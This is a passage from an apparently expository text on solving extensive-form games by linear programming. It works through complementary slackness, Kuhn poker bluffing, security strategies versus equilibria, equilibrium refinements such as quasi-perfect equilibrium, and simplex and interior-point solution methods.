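The weighting comes from the right-hand side of the constraints Eᵀu ≥ Ay. The entries of A contain the chance probabilities, and multiplying by y applies player 2's probabilities. Player 1's probabilities don't appear, so the value of {L, R} against player 2's plan would still be 0.2 × 11⅔ = 7/3 even if player 1 always picked l and play never reached that set.

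Player 2's values depend on player 1's plan in the same way. The set {p, q} has the value 7/3 because player 1 always picks r. If player 1 picked r only half the time and kept the same odds between L and R, the value would fall to 7/6. A player 2 who had to choose between p and q would still have an expected payoff of 11⅔.

Because the values are weighted, they can be added, and the root value of 13 is the sum of 2 from the immediate ending, 7/3 from {l, r} and 26/3 from {c, d}. In *Games with Sequential Actions*, a chapter of their textbook *Multiagent Systems*, Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) describe each value as the portion of the player's expected payoff that comes from that information set onward. Under this interpretation, the constraint for rL requires {L, R} to be worth at least as much as picking L there. The constraint for the empty sequence requires the root to be worth at least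 the payoff from the immediate ending plus the values of {l, r} and {c, d}.

If the opponent's plan prevents play from reaching an information set, the set's value is zero no matter what the player who moves there would do. An optimal plan can therefore include poor moves at that set, a problem the next section discusses.

### Moves that fall short

The left-hand side of each constraint minus the right-hand side is how far the corresponding sequence of player 1 falls short of the best available. For l, the constraint is u₁ ≥ 1 and u₁ = 7/3, so the difference is 7/3 − 1 = 4/3. The other six constraints hold with equality.

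| Sequence | ∅ | l | r | rL | rR | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall against player 2's plan | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight in player 1's plan | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

No sequence has both a positive shortfall and a positive weight. To see why, take any plan x and use Ex = e to write the gap between player 2's ceiling and player 1's actual payoff as

```
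e·u − xᵀAy  =  x·(Eᵀu − Ay)
```

The right-hand side is the sum of each sequence's weight times its shortfall. If x and y are optimal, the left-hand side is zero. The weights and shortfalls are never negative, so every product must also be zero. An optimal plan therefore gives no weight to any sequence that has a positive shortfall, a condition known as complementary slackness.

In the example, the equation becomes 13 − xᵀAy = (4/3)·x(l), which confirms that no optimal plan picks l. The coefficient 4/3 is the average amount Player 1 loses per game by always picking l. Player 1 chooses between l and r in 20 percent of games, and l gives 5 where r is worth 11⅔, so the loss is 0.2 × 6⅔ = 4/3. Raising the payoff after l would not change the value of the game until that payoff exceeded 11⅔.

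Complementary slackness also lets us find one player's plan from the other's. Since rL and rR both have positive weight, their constraints must hold with equality, which requires 2y(p) + 4y(q) = 3y(p) − y(q). Player 2 must therefore pick p five times as often as q. The same argument for c and d gives 2 + 4y(s) + 10y(t) = 4 + 6y(s) + 3y(t), so y(s) = 5/9. This is Player 2's only optimal plan.

If player 1 follows the security plan, player 2 has no reason to prefer these probabilities, because all four of player 2's pure strategies give player 1 an average of exactly 13. The probabilities prevent player 1 from gaining by changing plans. If player 2 always picked p, player 1 could switch to R and get 15 in branch one instead of 11⅔, which would raise the overall average to 13⅔.

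### Solving three-card poker

Kuhn solved the three-card game by hand in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950). Each player puts an ante of one unit into the pot and receives a card. Player 1 then checks or bets one more unit. After a bet, player 2 folds or calls. After a check, player 2 checks or bets, and player 1 must fold or call if player 2 bets. A player who folds loses the ante. Otherwise the higher card wins 1 unit if nobody has bet, or 2 units after a call.

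Each player's plan has 13 entries. The value of the game is −1/18, so player 1 loses about 0.056 units per game on average. Player 1's optimal plans depend on one number g, the probability of betting with a King, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Player 2 has only one optimal plan.

| Card | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bets with probability g/3; folds to a bet after checking | After a check, bets with probability 1/3; folds to a bet |
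| Queen | Checks; calls a bet with probability (1 + g)/3 | After a check, checks; calls a bet with probability 1/3 |
| King | Bets with probability g; calls a bet after checking | After a check, bets; calls a bet |

Against player 2's plan, player 1 expects −1 with a Jack, −1/3 with a Queen and 7/6 with a King. Each card comes up a third of the time, so the values of player 1's first three information sets are −1/3, −1/9 and 7/18, which add up to −1/18. Betting with a Queen lowers player 1's overall expected payoff by 1/18. After checking, calling a bet with a Jack or folding a King each lowers it by 1/6. Every optimal plan avoids these three moves. Kuhn suggested that player 1 loses on average because it has to take the initiative.

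### Why the solution contains bluffs

Betting with a Jack is a bluff, since player 1 cannot win if player 2 calls. The bluffs follow from the payoffs and information sets alone, without any reference to deception in the linear program.

Suppose that player 1 bets with every King and never with a Jack. A player 2 who holds a Queen then knows that a bet means a King, and folds. If player 1 also bets with a third of the Jacks, a Queen faces a King in three out of four bets and a Jack in the fourth. Calling gives player 2 an average of

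```
3/4 × (−2) + 1/4 × 2 = −1
```

which is exactly what folding costs. With fewer bluffs, player 2 should always fold a Queen, and with more, player 2 should always call. The ratio of one Jack to three Kings leaves player 2 with nothing to exploit. It is also the ratio at which player 2 bets after a check, where player 1 faces the same decision with a Queen.

Bluffing gains player 1 nothing against player 2's optimal plan. If player 1 bets with a Jack, player 2 folds a third of the time, and player 1 wins 1. Player 2 calls the other two thirds of the time, and player 1 loses 2. The average payoff is −1, the same as for checking and folding.

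Player 1 may also check with a King, which Kuhn called underbidding. This makes bluffing riskier for player 2, because player 1 may hold a King after checking. When player 1 bets Kings more often, fewer of the checked hands are Kings, so player 1 must call more often with a Queen to keep player 2 from bluffing profitably. The calling probability (1 + g)/3 therefore rises with g.

### When there are many optimal plans

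Once the three losing moves are gone, player 1 must still choose the probabilities of betting with a Jack, calling with a Queen and betting with a King. Player 2's plan mixes at two information sets, so complementary slackness requires player 1 to keep player 2 indifferent at both. This gives two equations in the three probabilities, so one probability remains free.

Kuhn found that this freedom depends on the size of the bet. Let a be the ante and b the bet. Player 1 is indifferent about bluffing with a Jack if player 2, holding a Queen, calls with probability (2a − b)/(2a + b), and indifferent about calling with a Queen if player 2 bluffs with probability b/(2a + b). With a King, player 1 is indifferent between betting and checking only if these two probabilities are equal, which requires b = a. If the bet is smaller than the ante, player 1 should bet every King and has a single optimal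 plan. If it is between one and two antes, player 1 should never bet first. When b = a, both kinds of play are optimal, and so is every mixture of them.

Writing the game as a payoff table makes the solution look much more complicated. After removing strategies that others make unnecessary, Kuhn's table had eight rows and four columns, with 12 basic optimal mixed strategies for player 1 and two for player 2. Every other optimal mixed strategy is an average of basic ones. Player 1's 12 strategies give only seven distinct sets of move probabilities, all on a single line segment, and player 2's two strategies give the same move probabilities.

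In any game, an average of two optimal plans is also optimal, because the constraints and the objective are linear. The optimal plans form a flat part of the polytope's boundary or, if every plan is optimal, the whole polytope. A solver normally returns one optimal plan, and the algorithm determines which one. The simplex method stops at a corner, which in three-card poker means g = 0 or g = 1, while other methods can stop in between. In *Kuhn Poker Description*, an online example, the solver gambit-logit returned an equilibrium in which player 1 opens with a bet 27 percent of the time. Under an optimal plan this frequency is 4g/9, so g was about 0.6. Player 1's expected payoff was −0.056, which is the same for every g.

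The plans differ in which of player 2's mistakes they exploit. Suppose player 2 plays optimally except that they always call a bet with a Jack. Player 1 then averages 1/9 with g = 1, because they win an extra unit whenever they have a King and player 2 has a Jack, but −1/18 with g = 0. If player 2's only mistake is to bet with a Queen after every check, player 1 averages −1/18 with g = 1 and 1/9 with g = 0. A player who expects a particular mistake can therefore pick an optimal plan that profits from it without giving up the guarantee.

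### Security strategies when the game is not zero-sum

If player 2's payoffs are not the negatives of player 1's, they need a separate matrix B. Player 1's security program contains A but not B, so it stays the same whatever player 2 wants. If player 2 wanted player 1 to do well in the example game, the two players could agree on r, L and c for player 1 and q and t for player 2, and player 1 would average 18. The security plan yields exactly 13 even against this player 2.

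Player 2's security program contains only B, so it is no longer the dual of player 1's program, and the two optimal values need not be related. The dual of player 1's program still produces a plan for player 2, but that plan now keeps player 1's expected payoff as low as possible, regardless of player 2's own payoff. Such plans are useful as threats. Shoham and Leyton-Brown explain that players in an infinitely repeated game can threaten to punish any deviator forever, and can thereby sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player at least what they would get under the harshest punishment.

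Two security strategies need not form an equilibrium. In the following game, player 1 picks the row and receives the first payoff in each cell, and player 2 picks the column and receives the second.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| Bottom | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each move with probability 1/2 and gets 3 on average. Player 1's security strategy is to pick top with probability 3/4, which also yields 3.

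| Probability of top | Player 1's payoff against left | Against right | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 (security strategy) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1/2 (equilibrium strategy) | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The security strategy makes player 1's payoff the same against both columns. The equilibrium strategy makes player 2's payoff the same for both columns, so player 2 is willing to randomize. In a zero-sum game one strategy can do both, because equalizing one player's payoffs also equalizes the other's. In this game, with the equilibrium strategy, player 1 would have to rely on player 2 to choose each column half the time, even though player 2 has no incentive to keep to those odds.

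Similarly, picking left with probability 1/4 guarantees player 2 an average of 3, while the equilibrium strategy guarantees only 2. But if both players use their security strategies, both have reason to switch. Player 2 could get 4.5 instead of 3 by always picking left, and player 1 could get 3.5 instead of 3 by always picking top.

Game theorists have disagreed about what players should do when an equilibrium gives them no more than their security level. In *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) recount that John Harsanyi recommended security strategies in such games in 1966. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler also leaned toward them in 1972, and in 1985 Aumann saw little reason for players to use their equilibrium strategies. In experiments by Morgan and Sefton (2002), people sometimes favored security strategies and sometimes equilibrium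 strategies.

The case for security strategies weakens if an opponent has a harmful move that they would never want to play. Ismail (2014), in *Maximin equilibrium*, starts with a similar game, in which the players can guarantee 3 and 4 and get the same amounts in equilibrium. He then gives each player a third move, which always pays the player who picks it 0 and gives the opponent a tiny loss if they stick to the old moves. The old equilibrium is still an equilibrium, because neither player wants to give up 3 or 4 to get 0. But every old strategy now risks a loss, so the new move, which guarantees 0, is the only security strategy. A security program can't rule out the opponent's harmful move, because it doesn't contain the opponent's payoffs.

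In other games, Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove, two players using security strategies can each get strictly more than in any equilibrium. This advantage can survive small changes to all the payoffs, so such games aren't rare coincidences. This is possible whenever both players have at least two moves and one has at least three.

Outside zero-sum games, equilibrium strategies are also no longer interchangeable. A player's equilibrium payoff is never below their security level, since they could always switch to a security strategy. But Hargreaves Heap and Seven point out that if the players follow different equilibria, both can end up below their security levels.

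### Why equilibria then need more than a linear program

In an equilibrium of a game that is not zero-sum, each plan must still be a best response to the other. Let u contain the values of player 1's information sets in terms of A, and let w contain those of player 2's in terms of B. Plans x and y form an equilibrium if and only if some u and w satisfy

```
Ex = e,  x ≥ 0,  Eᵀu ≥ Ay        x·(Eᵀu − Ay) = 0
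Fy = f,  y ≥ 0,  Fᵀw ≥ Bᵀx       y·(Fᵀw − Bᵀx) = 0
```

The conditions on the left are linear. Those on the right are complementary slackness for each player, and they multiply unknowns by unknowns. Without them, u and w could be arbitrarily large and any pair of plans would qualify. Adding the two conditions on the right gives

```
e·u + f·w = xᵀ(A + B)y
```

In a zero-sum game, A + B is zero, so the product of x and y disappears and only linear conditions remain. In other games, that product generally remains, and finding an equilibrium becomes a linear complementarity problem.

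This problem is still about as large as the tree. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel showed in 1996 that Carlton Lemke's algorithm solves it. Shoham and Leyton-Brown note that the algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case, but that running it on sequences is exponentially faster than using the corresponding method on the payoff table. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding an equilibrium of every two-player game, but computing a player's security strategy still takes only one linear program.

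## Is the strategy still sensible once play is under way?

Player 1 calculates a security strategy before the first move. During play, the players learn the outcomes of some chance moves, and one may see the other make a mistake. An optimal plan does not always make good use of this information.

### How an optimal plan returns a gift

Suppose that l in branch one of the example game gives player 1 a payoff of 15 instead of 5. Against good play, r is worth only 11⅔, so every optimal plan of player 1 now picks l, and the value of the game rises from 13 to 13⅔. If player 1 picks r by mistake, player 2 can hold the payoff in that branch to 11⅔, which is 3⅓ less than l gives.

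Player 2's program does not require player 2 to take this chance. It requires only that r be worth no more than 15 to player 1, because otherwise player 1 would switch to r. Any probability of p from 1/2 to 1 meets this condition.

| Probability of p | Payoff after r and L | Payoff after r and R | Most that player 1 can get after r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| 5/6 | 11⅔ | 11⅔ | 11⅔ |
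| 1 | 10 | 15 | 15 |

All three rows belong to optimal plans, and the simplex method can stop at any of them. With the top or bottom row, player 1 can make the mistake, continue with the better move and lose nothing. Player 1's own plan is also incomplete, because x(r) = 0 leaves the probabilities of L and R undefined.

In 1997, while computing strategies with their software package GALA, Koller and Pfeffer noticed that a maximin strategy may fail to exploit an opponent's mistake. *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) quotes their example of a player who can guarantee a win of $1. The opponent then makes a mistake that would let the player win $10,000 at once. A player following a maximin strategy may pass up the larger win and go on to collect the $1, because the strategy only has to guarantee that amount.

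In the modified example game, the part of the tree after r is a subgame, so player 2 can solve it separately and find the probability of 5/6. This remedy fails in games without subgames, such as Guess-the-Ace, from Miltersen and Sørensen's *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games* (2006). A dealer shuffles a deck of 52 cards. Player 1 can end the game with no payment, or offer player 2 $1,000 for correctly saying whether the top card is the ace of spades. Player 1 should never make the offer, so any answer is part of an optimal plan for player 2. The sequence-form solver in the software package Gambit returned a plan in which player 2 always answers yes. If player 1 did make the offer, answering yes would win player 2 about $19 on average, compared with about $981 for answering no.

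Poor moves can also occur at information sets that play does reach. Miltersen and Sørensen modify three-card poker to let a player who faces a bet raise it by another unit. In Gambit's solution, player 1 checks with the highest card, and player 2 sometimes bluffs with the lowest. Player 1 then calls instead of raising, despite being certain to have the better card. Raising gains nothing against optimal play, because a sensible opponent would fold, but it can gain against an opponent who might wrongly call.

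### Giving every sequence a small weight

Miltersen and Sørensen fix the problem by requiring both players to play every move with positive probability. For a small positive number ε, every sequence of k moves must have a weight of at least εᵏ. In the example game, player 1's weights for l, r, c and d must be at least ε, and those for rL and rR at least ε². Player 2's weights for p, q, s and t must also be at least ε.

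Let k(ε) and m(ε) be the lists of these minimum weights for player 1 and player 2. Player 1's program becomes

```
maximize    f·v + m(ε)·s
subject to  Ex = e,  x ≥ k(ε)
            Fᵀv + s ≤ Aᵀx,  s ≥ 0
```

At ε = 0 this program has the same optimal value as the original. The new variables s measure how far each of player 2's sequences falls short of the best one available. Player 2 has to give even a poor sequence its minimum weight, so player 1 gains at least that weight times the shortfall. Unlike the original program, the new one therefore gives a slightly higher value to strategies that make player 2 lose more by a mistake, which is enough to settle the choice between calling and raising in the poker example.

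In the modified example game, player 1 now gives r the minimum weight ε. Once r has positive weight, the choice between p and q affects the payoff, and so does the choice between L and R. The solution for branch one is

```
x(l) = 1 − ε     x(r) = ε     x(rL) = 2ε/3     x(rR) = ε/3
y(p) = 5/6       y(q) = 1/6
```

for every small enough ε. Player 2 therefore collects the gift. Player 1's weights for r, rL and rR all go to zero as ε shrinks, but the probability of L is x(rL)/x(r) = 2/3 throughout. It is essential to divide before taking the limit, because the limits of the weights alone would give 0/0.

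A solver can do this without choosing a numerical value for ε. It treats ε as a symbol and stores some of its numbers as polynomials, such as 2 + 3ε − ε². It compares two polynomials by their coefficients at the lowest power of ε where they differ, since that power dominates when ε is small enough. For example, 3ε is larger than 100ε². The simplex method needs only such comparisons and ordinary arithmetic, so it can run to the end with ε as a symbol. Each move probability is then a ratio of two polynomials, and their lowest-power terms determine its limit.

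### Which equilibrium the limit gives

The limit is still a pair of security strategies, so player 1 keeps all of the original guarantee. The limit also has two other properties.

One requirement is that the equilibrium be a sequential equilibrium, a concept that David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982. In a sequential equilibrium, each player has a belief at every information set, which assigns a probability to each decision point in it. Every move must be optimal given these beliefs and the strategies from there on. The beliefs must also be limits of those that result when every move has positive probability. In Guess-the-Ace, player 1 does not see the top card before making an offer, so player 2 must still believe that the ace of spades is on top with probability 1/52, and the only optimal answer is no.

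The limit also avoids dominated strategies, which never do better than a particular alternative and sometimes do worse. In the poker game with a raise, raising with the highest card dominates calling with it, even though a sequential equilibrium may include calling.

Eric van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium (1984) combines both properties, and Miltersen and Sørensen prove that their limit is a quasi-perfect equilibrium. Players in such an equilibrium allow for the opponent's possible future mistakes but not for their own. In Reinhard Selten's older extensive-form perfect equilibrium, they allow for both. The two concepts differ in a one-player game where the player can either take a safe payoff of 0 or make a risky move and then choose between 0 and −1,000.

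- Selten's version gives each move a probability of at least ε. The bad outcome then has at least ε times the weight of the risky move, so the player makes that move as rarely as possible.
- In Miltersen and Sørensen's version, the bad outcome must have weight ε² however often the player takes the risk. The risky move costs nothing extra, and the player may choose it every time.

Selten's version seems more cautious, but it can lead to dominated strategies. In 1995, Jean-François Mertens published a two-player, non-zero-sum voting game in which every extensive-form perfect equilibrium uses a dominated strategy.

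### Mistakes do not explain themselves

The minimum weights reflect an assumption about how mistakes happen, and other assumptions can give other answers. Ponssard studied this question more than thirty years before Miltersen and Sørensen. In *E-Bayesian Solutions of Zero-Sum Games in Extensive Form* (Ponssard, 1974), he added small minimum probabilities to his linear program for games in which only player 1 learns the state.

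In his main example, player 1 has a high card with probability 1/3 and a low card otherwise, and can drop out or raise by one or two units. Raising by one is always a mistake. If player 1 does it anyway, player 2 loses 1 by dropping, while calling loses 2 against a high card and wins 1 against a low one. Any probability of dropping from 1/3 to 1/2 is optimal for player 2, because it keeps the small raise unprofitable. If player 1 must raise by one with probability at least ε for each card, player 2 should drop with probability 1/3. If the only requirement is that player 2's information set be reached with probability at least ε, player 2 should drop with probability 4/9.

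Player 2 could also guess that the mistake usually comes from a low card and always call, which does better if the guess is right. But a player 1 who expects this can make the small raise with a high card and win 2, compared with 5/3 under optimal play. Ponssard describes this as a choice between treating the opponent as tricky and treating the opponent as stupid. The perturbed programs correspond to treating the opponent as tricky, because their solutions are always optimal plans, which keep the guarantee even when giving it up would profit more from a mistake.

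### The cost of computing a refinement

Miltersen and Sørensen prove that a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a zero-sum game with perfect recall can be found in polynomial time. Their proof replaces the symbol ε with a number so small that making it smaller would not change which variables are positive at the optimum. For a program with n equations whose largest coefficient has absolute value V, they use

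```
ε = ½ · n^(−n−1) · V^(−2n−1)
```

With n = 10 and V = 10, this is 5 × 10⁻³³. The number of digits grows only polynomially, but ordinary computer arithmetic cannot handle such numbers, and exact arithmetic is slow. Miltersen and Sørensen recommend the symbolic simplex method in practice, although it takes exponential time in the worst case.

Neither approach worked well in the experiments Farina, Gatti and Sandholm (2018) report in *Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games*. The symbolic method took 36 minutes on Leduc poker (a small game with two betting rounds) with three card ranks and 1,936 points in the tree. With five ranks, it did not finish in six hours. The tiny-number method finished, but needed an ε of about 10⁻⁵⁸⁸³.

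Their own algorithm starts with a much larger ε, solves the program, and tests whether the same set of variables would remain optimal as ε goes to zero. If not, it halves ε and tries again. The test expands each optimality condition as a series in ε and checks the sign of its first nonzero term. For Leduc poker with five ranks, ε = 1/2560 was small enough. The following table compares the times for Leduc poker and Goofspiel, a bidding game played with cards.

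| Game | Points in the tree | Any equilibrium | Quasi-perfect, tiny ε | Quasi-perfect, new algorithm | Extensive-form perfect, new algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-card Kuhn poker | 55 | 0.001 s | 0.03 s | 0.08 s | 0.006 s |
| Leduc poker, 5 ranks | 9,376 | 0.4 s | 28 min | 7 s | 1 min |
| Leduc poker, 9 ranks | 55,216 | 5 s | over 6 h | 52 s | 23 min |
| Goofspiel, 4 ranks | 54,421 | 1 min | over 6 h | 3.4 min | 2.5 min |

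In the largest poker game, computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium takes about ten times as long as computing an arbitrary equilibrium, and computing an extensive-form perfect equilibrium takes almost 300 times as long.

How much a player gains from this extra work depends on the opponent. Farina and colleagues cite experiments by Čermák, Bošanský and Lisý (2014) on two small poker games with two models of opponent mistakes. In these experiments, just avoiding dominated strategies did as well as playing a quasi-perfect equilibrium, though this isn't true in general. The poker program Libratus beat top professionals in 2017 with strategies that approximated an equilibrium without any equilibrium refinement.

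Farina and colleagues also listed as an open problem whether an efficient algorithm could find proper equilibria in game trees. In a proper equilibrium, which Roger Myerson proposed in 1978, players make larger mistakes less often than smaller ones, so the minimum probabilities depend on the strategies themselves. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for the zero-sum case. It uses the restriction described earlier, under which the move probabilities at an information set are a mixture of the reorderings of a fixed list of numbers. A player does best by giving the largest number to the best move, the next largest to the second best, and so on. If each number is much smaller than the one before, worse moves become much rarer, and the constraints do not need to specify in advance which moves are worse.

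### Aumann and Maschler's objection

Refinements select among optimal plans, so they cannot help if the only optimal plan looks unreasonable during play. In *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, Aumann and Maschler (1972) argued that this can happen. They accepted the minimax solution for payoff tables, but doubted that players of a game tree with perfect recall should always follow it.

In the main example of Kono's *Nash Equilibrium vs. Maximin Strategy* (2013), chance picks one of two states, and player 1 moves in only one of them. Player 2 then moves without knowing the state or what player 1 did. The payoffs below are illustrative, and each state has probability 1/2.

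| | Player 2 picks left | Player 2 picks right |
|---|---|---|
| State A, player 1 picks up | 4 | 0 |
| State A, player 1 picks down | 0 | 4 |
| State B, player 1 does not move | 0 | 2 |

Let z be the probability that player 1 picks up. Before play starts, player 1's expected payoff is 2z against left and 3 − 2z against right. The two are equal at z = 3/4, which guarantees player 1 an expected payoff of 1.5. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 1.5 by choosing left and right with equal probability, so 1.5 is the security level.

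Now suppose chance has picked state A and player 1 is about to move. From here on, picking up with probability 3/4 yields 3 against left but only 1 against right, while z = 1/2 yields 2 against either.

| Player 1's strategy | Before play: left | Before play: right | Guarantee before play | State A: left | State A: right | Guarantee in state A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up with probability 3/4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
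| Up with probability 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The security strategy has the better guarantee before play but the worse one when player 1 has to act. This is awkward because player 1 acts only in state A, and so always knows that state B has not occurred, yet the optimal z depends on how likely state B was. If state A had probability 2/3, z would be 5/8, and if it had probability 1/3, player 1 would always pick up.

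Perturbing the program changes nothing here. Each player has only one optimal plan, and play reaches every information set with positive probability.

The conflict does not arise in the original example game. When player 1 chooses between c and d, player 2's choice between s and t matters only in branch three, which player 1 has not ruled out. In the game with two states, player 2 makes a single choice that applies to both states, one of which player 1 has ruled out.

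### The replies

The objection started a short debate in *Management Science*. P. T. Taylor declared minimax "rehabilitated" in a two-page reply later in 1972, and Davis (1974) followed with *Some Further Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*. Maschler and Aumann (1974) answered both in the one-page *Response to Taylor's "Resolution of a Paradox"*, published in the same issue as Davis's paper.

One can defend the minimax strategy using the numbers above. It guarantees player 1 only 1 in state A because player 2 might pick right, but player 2 can't do this in state A alone. Picking right also gives player 1 a payoff of 2 in state B, so the average stays at 1.5. If player 1 switched to z = 1/2 whenever state A came up, player 2 could always pick left. Player 1 would then get 2 in state A and nothing in state B, for an average of 1. Switching therefore improves player 1's guarantee in state A but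 lowers the guarantee for the whole game from 1.5 to 1.

This answers the objection for someone who will play the game many times, or who chooses a strategy in advance and can commit to it, for example by giving an agent written instructions. It is less convincing to a player who is already in state A and will play only once, because that player can no longer benefit from the payoff of 2 in state B. If such a player cares only about the worst case from this point on, they should choose z = 1/2.

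Kono takes this side and recommends calculating a new maximin strategy when player 1 learns the state. He adds that an equilibrium analysis cannot simply start from state A, because player 2 does not know that play has reached it.

Ponssard (1974), in *Behavioral Strategies in Zero Sum Games in Extensive Form*, distinguishes two properties that an optimal strategy has at the start of a zero-sum game: it is a best response to the opponent's optimal strategy, and it has the best guarantee. At later information sets that play can reach under the optimal strategies, only the first property is certain to hold. In the game with two states, player 2's optimal strategy gives player 1 an average of 2 in state A whatever player 1 does, so z = 3/4 is still a best response there, but it no longer has the best guarantee.

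Ponssard shows the same split in a poker game in which high and low cards are equally likely. After a raise of two units, player 2 loses 1 by dropping. Calling loses 3 against a high card and wins 2 against a low one. Under player 1's optimal strategy, three out of five such raises come from a high card, so dropping and calling both lose 1 on average. Player 2's optimal strategy is to drop with probability 2/3. If player 1 raised only with high cards, this strategy would lose 5/3 on average after a raise, while always dropping would still lose only 1. But if player 2 always dropped, player 1 could raise with every card, and player 2 would lose at least 1 per game on average instead of 5/6.

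A player who still expects the opponent to play optimally therefore has no reason to abandon the security strategy after reaching such an information set. But the player may lose the original reason for choosing it, which was that it offered the best protection without assuming anything about the opponent.

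## How are these programs solved, and how large a game can they handle?

General linear programming software can solve player 1's program without using the fact that it comes from a game. The choice of method hardly matters for the example game, whose program has 10 variables and 9 constraints, but for a large game it affects whether the program fits in memory and whether the answer is exact or approximate.

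### The simplex method

The constraints of player 1's program define a region in the space of x and v. Dantzig's simplex method starts at a corner of this region and moves to another corner along an edge on which v₀ increases. It repeats this step until no edge from the current corner increases v₀.

Some of these corners are not pure strategies. In a program with 10 variables, a corner is a feasible point where 10 independent constraints hold with equality. At the security plan, these are the four plan equations, x(l) = 0, and the five inequalities for player 2's sequences. The security plan is therefore a corner of the program's region, although it is not a corner of the prism of plans.

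Suppose the method starts at the pure strategy (r, L, d), which guarantees 11. Shifting weight from r to l would lower v₀ by 1 per unit, shifting it from L to R would raise v₀ by 1, and shifting it from d to c would raise v₀ by 5. Under the usual rule, the method makes the shift with the largest gain per unit, so it moves weight from d to c until player 2's move s becomes as good a reply as t. It then moves weight from L to R until q is as good a reply as p.

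| Corner | x(rL) | x(rR) | x(c) | x(d) | v₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| After one step | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 12⅔ |
| After two steps | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 13 |

From the last corner, shifting weight to l would lower v₀ by 4/3 per unit, the shortfall of l computed earlier, and no other edge increases v₀. A player who stops this version of the method early still has a plan that guarantees the current v₀.

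In the worst case, the simplex method visits exponentially many corners, but it rarely needs many steps in practice. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) notes that Warren Hirsch's conjecture from the 1950s would have helped explain this. The conjecture was that a path of at most n − d edges joins any two corners of a d-dimensional polytope with n flat sides. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded this limit by only about 5 percent. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which allowed the limit to be any polynomial in n and d, stayed open until November 2026, when OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof.

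Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that, as a consequence, no rule for choosing edges can make the simplex method polynomial for every linear program if the method moves only between exact corners. This matters little in practice because the smallest polytope in the construction has a dimension of 10 to the power 10¹⁹, and real solvers don't follow the edges exactly. They often shift the constraints slightly, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that a simplex method with such shifts runs in polynomial time.

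### Interior-point methods

Interior-point methods, also called barrier methods, approach the optimum through the inside of the feasible region. At an optimum, each sequence's weight times its shortfall is zero, for both players. An interior-point method instead sets each of these products to a small positive number μ. It solves the resulting problem approximately, then reduces μ and solves again, starting from the previous solution.

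Adding up all the products gives the gap between player 2's ceiling and player 1's guarantee:

```
e·u − f·v = μ · (number of both players' sequences)
```

The example game has 7 + 5 = 12 sequences, so μ = 10⁻⁸ leaves a gap of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. The weight of l is then about 0.75 × 10⁻⁸ instead of zero, because its shortfall is about 4/3.

If a player has many optimal plans, the method approaches a point inside the set of these plans instead of a corner. Solvers have an extra stage called crossover, which moves from that point to a corner.

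The worst-case running time is polynomial, and the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of digits of accuracy. But each round solves a system of linear equations about as large as the program, usually by factoring a matrix, and the factors can have many more nonzero entries than the program itself. *D-PDLP* (2026), a paper on solving linear programs with several graphics processors, notes that these factorizations are hard to spread over many processors. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, conclude that for most real-world games the program is much too large, so either it does not fit in memory or the steps of both methods require too much computation.

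### Exact fractions

Both methods normally calculate with about 16 significant digits and accept tiny violations of the constraints. This is accurate enough for playing well but not for proving that a game's value is exactly −1/18, for example. A simplex solver can avoid rounding by storing every number as a fraction. The number of digits in each numerator and denominator is polynomial in the size of the program, but it can reach thousands in a large one. Such long numbers take up memory and slow every step.

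It's often cheaper to use exact arithmetic only at the end. The solver runs with ordinary numbers, records which constraints hold with equality at the final corner, and solves those equations once in fractions. For the security plan, the equations

```
2x(rL) + 3x(rR) = 4x(rL) − x(rR)
x(rL) + x(rR) = 1
```

give 2/3 and 1/3 instead of 0.6667 and 0.3333. The solver then checks the remaining constraints and the dual solution exactly. An interior-point solution needs crossover first, because none of its inequalities holds with equality.

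### Making the number of steps independent of the digits

The ellipsoid method runs in what Huiberts calls weakly polynomial time, meaning that more digits in the data increase the number of arithmetic operations as well as the time each one takes. The standard bounds for interior-point methods depend on the number of digits in the same way. Changing a payoff from 5 to 5.00000001 therefore raises the bound on the number of steps, even though the game tree is the same size. By contrast, the backward pass that computes a best response does the same number of additions, multiplications and comparisons whatever the numbers are.

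A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming would share this property, and Stephen Smale included the search for one in his 1998 list of major open problems. Éva Tardos came close in 1986 with an algorithm whose number of steps depends on the digits in the constraint matrix but not on those in the objective or right-hand sides. Her algorithm is strongly polynomial for the best-response program, where the payoffs appear only in the objective and the entries of F are 0, 1 and −1. But when player 1's plan x is also a variable, Aᵀx becomes part of the constraints, so the number of steps again depends on the digits of the payoffs and chance probabilities.

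Tardos's algorithm was already good enough for games in which the entries of A are small integers, possibly after rescaling. In three-card poker, for example, multiplying A by 6 makes every nonzero entry 1, −1, 2 or −2. The question remained open for other games.

Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2024) found a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs in which every constraint contains at most two variables, or every variable appears in at most two constraints. The program for even the small example game meets neither condition. Its inequality for t contains v₂, x(c) and x(d), and x(c) appears in four constraints.

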